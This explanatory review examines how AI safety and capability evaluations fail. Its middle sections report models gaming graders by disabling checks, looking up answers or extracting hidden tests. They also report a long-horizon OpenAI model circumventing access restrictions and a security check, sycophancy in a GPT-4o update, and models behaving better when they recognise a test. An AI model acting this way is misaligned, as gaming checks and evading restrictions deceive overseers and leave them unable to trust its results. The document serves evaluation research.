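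A high classification rate shows that a test is recognisable, but the model may not have recognised it while working on the task. The 26.8% figure is better evidence of recognition during the task, but it comes largely from one set of sabotage scenarios, which contributed about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.7%. In 8 of the 15 scheming sets, the model never mentioned being in an alignment test. A mention also doesn't prove that the model behaved differently. Transcript reviews examine that question more closely.

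Still, the study's clearest result is that its simulated conversations resemble real ones. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the simulation should reduce that distortion, at least in ordinary chat.

### What the sample and the grader leave out

The forecasts and the real rates both exclude some of ChatGPT's riskier uses. The sample contains only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, which someone planning a crime might well choose, as well as business accounts, conversations with attached files, and companies that build their own products on the models. OpenAI may also train on these users' data, so a new model could have been trained on some of the conversations later used to test it.

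Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, the forecast and the rate measured after release will both be half the true rate, so they will still match. For several behaviours, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning. For example, it counts a fabricated fact when the reasoning indicates that the model knows the claim is false. A model that stopped writing this down would seem to have improved.

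The simulation covers only one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, so this limit may matter little for the average rates they tracked. It matters more when a user rephrases a request until the model complies, or when a user's delusions grow over weeks of conversation. The simulation also replays old conversations, so it leaves out how users would have responded to the new model.

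The rates also measure how often a behaviour occurs, not how much harm it does. GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty about 67 times as often as it gave unsafe help with self-harm (247 against 3.7 replies per 100,000), but that does not make concealed uncertainty 67 times as serious.

Rare failures may not appear in the sample. OpenAI says its experiments can detect failures down to a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 80 times a week even if each user had only one conversation. Williams and colleagues recommend adversarial tests for such cases and propose oversampling risky conversations, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

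The audit for new misbehaviour has similar limits. It found no new type in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but this rules out only types that occur in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and only if the audit detects every type that appears ten times or more. The only evidence that it can find new types is that it would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the simulation would have contained only about three cases, and the audit could easily have missed it.

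OpenAI now publishes such forecasts in the safety reports for its models. In the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI warns that the forecasts reflect "a particular point in time" and become less accurate as usage and its own processing change. Outsiders cannot check the forecasts or the outcomes, because both depend on private conversations.

### A version for outsiders

Researchers outside the company can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the collection that Yu and colleagues used to weight refusal rates. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

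A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), compared WildChat results with real rates for five OpenAI models. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 500 replies from one that occurs once in 50,000, but not to detect a doubling in a behaviour's rate.

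WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have only one or two user messages. The errors for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. An outside auditor would therefore learn least about agentic use, which is also the kind of use that has changed most since 2024.

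Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned conduct rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of these models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misalignment, and the two tests ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising because Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. They suggest that everyday behaviour may predict serious misconduct, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults. WildChat would be a useful guide to serious risks only if the first explanation is correct, and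 the data don't show which one is.

Sheahan and Carroll note that an OpenAI judge may also favour other OpenAI models. Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. They also had no real rates for other companies' models to check the results against.

### The GPT-4o update

Incidents also allow tests to be compared with real use. The best-documented one is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard tests generally looked good before the release and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the users over the expert testers.

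The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a similar account, based on interviews with current and former employees. OpenAI narrowed many candidates to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, then tried those on users. People preferred one version's replies and were more likely to come back daily when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too eager to validate users, but OpenAI released it anyway. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so the gap in testing wasn't due to a lack of known methods.

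The trial with users was about as realistic as a test can be, because people asked their own questions in the real product. It failed because OpenAI measured whether users liked the responses, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to train the model, so the trial rewarded much the same quality as the training had.

Deployment simulation could have failed in the same way. It makes the prompts realistic, but it catches sycophancy only if someone tells the grader to look for it or it turns up in the audit. The 20 behaviours in the 2026 study don't include sycophancy by name. The closest are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, and the real rate of emotional reliance was three times the forecast.

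### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's existing tests missed a different kind of failure in a model that the company trained to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model misbehaved when employees used it internally under monitoring. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way around a restriction on outside access, then published a result that its instructions had told it to share only within the company. In another, it got past a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI then paused access to the model.

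Earlier models gave up after a few minutes when they met such restrictions, so a test designed for them could be short. The new model persisted, which made the same test unrepresentative. Replaying single chat replies wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole task. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and has reported no serious circumvention in the weeks since. But OpenAI gives no rates, and success on replayed incidents is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. OpenAI also concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

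### Why incidents don't give a rate

A single incident can prove that a model can pass a developer's tests and still misbehave seriously in use. To work out how often this happens, we need to know how many models passed comparable tests and how many of those later misbehaved. Suppose 100 models pass and five later misbehave seriously, but the public hears about only three. Someone who reads the three reports can't calculate the 5% rate, because they don't know that 100 models passed or that two cases went unreported.

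Even within one product, the number of incidents depends on what qualifies as one. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and withdrawn one for sycophancy, a failure rate of one in five if only withdrawals count. At least two failed if the count includes updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he said this of "the last couple of" updates, including the March version that the company went back to.

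Counting injured users is no easier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The true number could be much higher, since journalists learn only of cases that someone reports. Some of these people might also have had a crisis without ChatGPT. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate has a known denominator, but it doesn't separate people whom ChatGPT made worse from people who were already ill.

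## Transcript reviews of models that exploit or recognise the test

An AI agent can sometimes get a good score without doing the task. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to repair a program and counts the repair as a success if the program passes a set of automatic checks. The agent can fix the fault or switch off the check that detects it. The score is the same either way, so the evaluator has to look at what the agent did.

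Evaluators read transcripts to check whether a model exploited or recognised the test. A transcript logs the agent's instructions, actions and results, along with any reasoning it wrote down. Transcripts show that a model can optimise for the score even if its developer never tried to game the test.

### Cheating as the evaluator sees it

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its past transcripts for cheating by models and published the results in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task "is intended to measure and its implementation", in a way that undermines the measurement. An accompanying page, NIST's *Background*, explains that whether something counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. A model that misreads an ambiguous instruction therefore cheats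 just as much as one that ignores a clear rule. This makes sense for judging a score, which is too high in both cases, but it means that the cheating rate doesn't measure how often models are dishonest.

CAISI distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer during the test, which can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model's training data. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the scoring program without solving the problem.

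Other evaluators had already found both kinds. NIST lists a case in which the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. The drop is only a rough measure of cheating, because the site also has material that models could legitimately use, and answers may have been available elsewhere.

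Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating by building "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, in which the tasks have no honest solution. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. But models probably cheat more on these tasks than on ordinary ones, so the rates don't show how much cheating inflates ordinary scores.

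### CAISI's own counts

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes how CAISI used several language models to review transcripts because there were too many for people to read. CAISI gave the models each transcript, the intended solution and examples of known tricks. The models rated suspected cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which the cheating had succeeded.

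| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of transcripts where cheating succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (attacks on known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

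These figures are lower bounds, and they pool models that behaved differently. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks, and OpenAI's o4-mini accounted for all five cases of grader gaming, a rate of 1% for that model. The CVE-Bench result partly reflects faulty tasks, since there were only 15 tasks and several models found the same loopholes.

Occasional spot checks would probably miss cheating at the lower rates. If 0.3% of transcripts contain successful cheating, a random sample of 100 will contain none about three times out of four.

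CAISI reports that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model guessed at a Cybench answer at least once instead of solving the exercise, and none guessed correctly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers newer models, and all those tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, but this isn't comparable with CAISI's percentages, which count only successes. Unlike the study with impossible tasks, AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and it suspects that the details of a model's training matter more.

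Closing loopholes may make a test less realistic. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits hacking tests to package downloads and approved websites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, whereas real programmers and attackers can use the whole internet. CAISI also rewrote its rules because the old ones forbade some reasonable research and did not rule out some shortcuts. The clearer rules also reduced reviewers' false alarms.

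### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When cheating is common, how an evaluator counts it can determine the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that on a suite of software tasks, it had detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, the model extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers.

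METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Like AISI's 80% horizon, it counts the time a human expert would need, here for tasks that the model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks much faster than people. METR fits a curve to the results, which can take this form:

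$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a 2-hour task and 20% on an 8-hour task.

The evaluator has to classify each run before fitting the curve. Suppose a model attempts one long task six times, with one honest success, two honest failures and three runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluator discards those runs and 67% if cheating counts as success. METR's data for Sol gave these results:

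| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solved the task within the rules. A customer who needs working software would also reject a program that merely defeats the tests. But this scoring method gives no credit for tasks the model could have solved honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut.

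Discarding the runs treats them as missing data, since they don't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. This would be fair if cheating were unrelated to difficulty. In Sol's case, discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as success measures whether the model reached the required result by any means. This can be relevant to security, because a model that finds holes in a test environment may find holes in other systems. It is a much less useful measure of programming ability, because most real programming jobs don't come with a hidden answer.

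METR considers none of the three figures robust. They depend on which cheating METR detected and how it treated those cases, and the prompts and task instructions may also have affected how often the model cheated. Two of the estimates are far above 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the suite's measurements above that length are unreliable. The estimates are rough even without much cheating. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the measure's creators gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

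METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, so its own standard test contributed little to the judgment.

In November 2026, METR released an updated measurement with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks help measure longer horizons, but evaluators still have to decide how to count runs where the model cheats.

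### The case for reading the logs

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should examine logs routinely. They read hundreds of agent logs from prominent benchmarks and leaderboards, then compared the problems they found with reports from CAISI, AISI, METR and Apollo Research. Their sample wasn't random, so the review shows what can go wrong but not how often.

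They group the problems into three threats:

- **Internal validity:** the score misrepresents what the agent can do. Cheating inflates scores, but errors can also lower them. One scoring bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on a set of METR's tasks 16% too low.
- **External validity:** the agent has the ability, but the result doesn't carry over to real work. In a METR study, the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests.
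- **Safety evaluation:** the score hides harmful actions. Some customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

Kirgis and colleagues used the airline part of τ-bench as their case study. In it, an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow company policy. They found that the scorer rejected some good answers, and they judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed because of conflicts with the policy, ambiguous instructions, or database and grading errors.

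Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent would complete in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. These figures imply an average of only 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so removing them was bound to nearly double the result. The team started by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed. If it mistook a few hard tasks for flawed ones, the corrected score is too high.

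In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. The logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though their overall scores were roughly equal. An airline choosing by score alone could easily pick the model more likely to grant improper refunds.

Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle that evaluators should build better benchmarks, but they doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer. They answer the objection that only results matter, however a model achieves them, by arguing that a benchmark exists to predict performance elsewhere, where the shortcut may not be available. This argument is convincing for shortcuts that depend on the test, such as a leaked answer, but less so for an unplanned solution that would also work in practice.

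### What reviewers don't see

Reviewing transcripts introduces errors of its own. Kirgis and colleagues compared their list of flawed τ-bench tasks with one that an Amazon team had made by hand. The two teams agreed on 41 of 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues considered flawed and 12 that they considered sound. Excess flags waste people's time, but the score stays inflated when a reviewer misses cheating.

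AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

A transcript usually shows the command that starts a program, but it may not show everything the program does afterwards, particularly on another computer. In one AISI test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. Network records can therefore show actions that a transcript review might miss.

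AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and believes that no undetected cheating has affected them, but acknowledges that this may become harder to guarantee as models improve. A low count of detected misconduct is also ambiguous. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

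### The evaluation differential

A model that recognises a test may behave better without breaking any rule, and its transcript may contain nothing suspicious. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose measuring the change in behaviour directly:

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

*P<sub>T</sub>* is how often a model shows a particular behaviour on tasks in a test-like setting. *P<sub>D</sub>* is how often it does so on the same tasks in a setting that resembles ordinary use. The grader has to apply the same standard in both settings. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model could deceive people less during tests but make factual errors equally often in both settings.

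In one worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If the differential (the test rate minus the rate in use) is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false, although the test seemed to support it. Some other claims hold whatever the differential is. For example, a model that broke into a system during a test has shown that it can do so under those conditions.

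To compare different behaviours, Vishwarupe and colleagues divide the differential by the typical spread of the scores in the two settings. With rates of 5% and 25%, the spread is about 0.34, which gives a normalised differential of about −0.58.

They also prove that an average over both settings can't reveal the differential. If the settings have equal weight, a model that always behaves well in tests and never in use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both. Most benchmarks provide even less information, because they include no ordinary use.

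One proposed audit starts with two versions of each task, one that looks like a test and one that resembles ordinary use. People who don't know which is which try to tell them apart. The auditor then runs the same version of the model on both, compares the results, and removes suspected clues one at a time to see which ones change the model's behaviour.

Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied this framework only to published incidents, none of which included the full comparison. Anthropic found internal signs that its model recognised it was being tested on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1% of the real conversations it examined. Anthropic didn't measure whether the model behaved differently on matched versions of the tasks.

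An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research provides better evidence that recognising a test affects how models behave. Models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and fewer when the researchers introduced such reasoning. Part of the good behaviour in those tests therefore depended on the models' awareness of being tested. The experiment doesn't show how often models act covertly after release, because a test still differs from ordinary use even when that awareness is suppressed.

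A model's behaviour can also differ greatly between tests and real use without the model recognising the test. Calculator hacking was far more common in real use than in Williams and colleagues' simulations, probably because the software differed.

### Safe tests and dangerous use

Some alignment researchers argue that testing can never fully match real use, because an evaluator has to make sure that a model can't do serious damage before it is trusted, while a useful product often needs real access to files, money or other systems. A capable model with harmful goals could therefore behave well until it found an opportunity that no responsible evaluator would have given it. It could do this without recognising every test, as long as it recognised some of the real opportunities.

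The same problem affects attempts to measure test recognition. An auditor can compare a model's behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in a realistic imitation of use, but the imitation also has to be safe. The model might treat both as tests and behave well in each, so that the auditor finds no difference, and then act differently after release.

The argument is strongest for actions that would cause serious damage if they were real, such as sabotaging a power network. It is weak for fabricated facts or flattery, because an evaluator can safely let a model produce either. It also depends on the model being able and inclined to wait for the right moment. In all the cheating described above, the models took shortcuts during the tests instead of waiting.

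One reply is that present models have limited abilities, so evaluators may be able to show that these models can't tell a test from real use. Human testers could look for clues that a model might use, and evaluators could then remove them. Another proposal is to check whether the model can distinguish an artificial test from an artificial deployment. If that is easier than distinguishing a real test from real deployment, a model that can't do it presumably can't make the real distinction either. But it is hard to prove that the artificial version is easier, because something as simple as a date later than any used in testing could reveal real use.

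Evaluators can also accept some risk to make tests more realistic. In one evaluation, AISI switched off the developers' filters against hacking and gave models open internet access to match what a capable human attacker would have. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through an anonymity network.

Developers could instead extend a model's access in small, monitored steps after release, so that each step resembles the one before. This would provide evidence from real use and limit the damage from an early failure. But a model waiting for a much larger opportunity could behave well at every step until it got one.

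## Records of developers optimising for the score

Developers can raise a score in more ways than a model can during a single test run, because they choose the training data, decide which version to submit and can often try several versions first. Audits, leaderboard data and company statements document four ways scores have risen: test answers got into the training data, developers trained models for the type of question on the test, they submitted many versions and kept the best result, or they submitted a version that differed from the released one. None of these necessarily breaks a written rule, and test answers can get into training data without anyone noticing.

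### Test answers in the training data

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repair tasks on which CAISI also found cheating. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the answers during training, and many of the tasks they still failed were faulty.

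The tasks come from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. Its solution counts if it passes hidden tests that programmers wrote for the original fix. Many AI developers train models on public code, so the original fix may be in the training data.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorised about the tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and 15 turns per task to question each model, and a separate judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks, and Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

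These examples show that the models had seen some of the material. But OpenAI doesn't publish the number of tasks each model remembered, so outsiders can't calculate how many points contamination added. The audit doesn't show intent either, since training on public code without careful filtering could produce the same result.

Contamination is also hard to filter out. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), paraphrased test items can get past filters that match text, and contamination can arrive indirectly through datasets that others derived from a benchmark.

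### Faulty tests that reward memory

The faulty tasks made the contamination worse. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit may contain more.

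In one of these problems, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A correct fix that uses another name fails, so a model that remembers the original fix is more likely to pass than one that works out its own.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They are worth about 6 points, as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, so memory may not explain the whole rise. But once models have solved most of the sound tasks, much of the remaining room for improvement is in tasks where remembering the answer helps.

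OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

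The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 solved tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. For about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. That leaves at least 36 tasks that the model passed even though the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the same calculation leaves at least 26. The model may have guessed well, remembered the answers or found them during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

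### Training for the type of question

A developer can keep every test item out of the training data and still prepare a model for the test. For example, training on other multiple-choice questions will help a model on a multiple-choice test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable. Their study covers models up to 2024 and is older than most of the evidence on current systems, but it has an unusually clear design.

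They tested 56 base models, which had only been through pretraining, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then compared models from before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention practices of this kind:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

*A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c<sub>e</sub>* is the point where models start to do better than guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. α measures how quickly accuracy rises with computing power.

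Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained all the models on the same task data to remove any advantage from preparation. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. In another experiment, they trained only copies of older models this way and measured how much they gained.

| Difference in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
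|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same lead after equal task training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models' gain from task training | 8.6 | 22.3 |

Equal preparation removed almost all of the newer models' lead, and preparing only the older models created a lead of about the same size. Memorised test items could produce the first result, so the study also used ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that normally don't list the answer options. Newer models had no significant lead on these benchmarks. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, a lead appeared, about as large as the one on MMLU. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have led in the original format too.

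Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the score is meant to measure. A company that needs a model to pick from a list of options benefits if the model has practised on such lists. But the 19-point lead would have misled anyone who took it as a sign that newer models reason better for the same computing power.

Later evidence comes from Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena or Arena), a public website where users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, with another model as the judge. The copy trained on no Arena data beat a comparison model 23.5% of the time. With 30% Arena data the rate was 42.7%, and with 70% it was 49.9%. MMLU scores fell from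 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting to the leaderboard. Arena objects in *Our response* that a fixed set of prompts with an automatic judge doesn't represent live votes by people. The MMLU comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a chatbot could get better at answering everyday requests without knowing more facts. A fresh set of ordinary requests from outside Arena would have been a better check.

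Developers now create training tasks for agents in much the same way. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of a command-line benchmark. The check covers exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. It is a sensible precaution against contamination, but a training set can pass it and still prepare a model for the kind of task on the benchmark.

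### The best of 27 versions

A developer can also submit several candidate models and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 private versions on Arena shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Google had 10 between January and March. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release.

The expected best score among *n* versions is roughly

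$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + k_n\,\sigma$$

where µ is the average score, σ is the typical spread between versions and *k<sub>n</sub>* grows slowly with *n*. For scores that follow a bell curve, *k* is about 1.5 for 10 versions and 2.0 for 27. The benefit therefore depends mostly on the spread, which can come from luck with the votes or from real differences between the versions.

Estimates of the distortion differ. Singh and colleagues report two gains from their simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and, elsewhere in the paper, about 50 points from testing 20. By the formula, the first requires a spread of about 65 points and the second about 27. Arena replies that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, and estimates the distortion at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that is 11 points ahead wins 51.6% of its comparisons,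 and one 100 points ahead wins 64%.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the live site without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The 95% intervals extend about 21 points either way, a standard error of about 11, so the 17-point difference is ordinary chance, as Arena says. But a developer can exploit chance by keeping the higher score. With the same standard error, the best of 10 identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22.

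This bias shrinks as new votes come in. If a version's score is 17 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 votes cut the expected error to about 8.5. Arena announced that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after release. This is a reasonable correction for luck, but a company can still advertise the first score on launch day.

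More votes don't change the part of the gain that comes from real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues also submitted two distinct versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that is less likely to be chance. Arena argues that a benchmark is meant to help developers find their best model. This is right if Arena's voters want what other users need, but people can prefer replies that are bad for them, as they did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery.

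Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since many of the researchers behind the paper worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena says that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so how much Meta benefited remains unknown.

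### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick gave an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*). The downloadable version was different. The experimental version wrote longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the released version to the site and changed its policies. Meta told reporters that it had experimented with a chat-optimised version "that also performs well on LM Arena", according to The Technology Express. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules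 didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers weren't told that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, based on many benchmarks combined. The ranking covers only the released version, so it doesn't show how much the customisation helped on Arena.

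The problem may have gone beyond Arena. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. LeCun was leaving Meta and was critical of its AI work, so his account isn't neutral. If it is accurate, no single model achieved all the scores in the launch results.

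### How much of this applies to safety tests

All these cases concern tests of ability or popularity. They show that developers sometimes optimise for a published score, but not how often this happens with safety scores. Public evidence on that question is thin, and the frequency can't be inferred from the coding and chatbot cases because the incentives differ. Perhaps few customers choose a model for its safety score, whereas a high coding score helps sell it.

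A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is convenient for the developer. Contamination would work against the developer, because a model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is. A developer who wanted a reassuring result would more likely use a weak scaffold or a small budget. Faulty tests that reject correct solutions could also lower the score. OpenAI links its coding audits to safety because it uses such results in decisions about releasing models, and it warns that flawed tests can distort safety cases.

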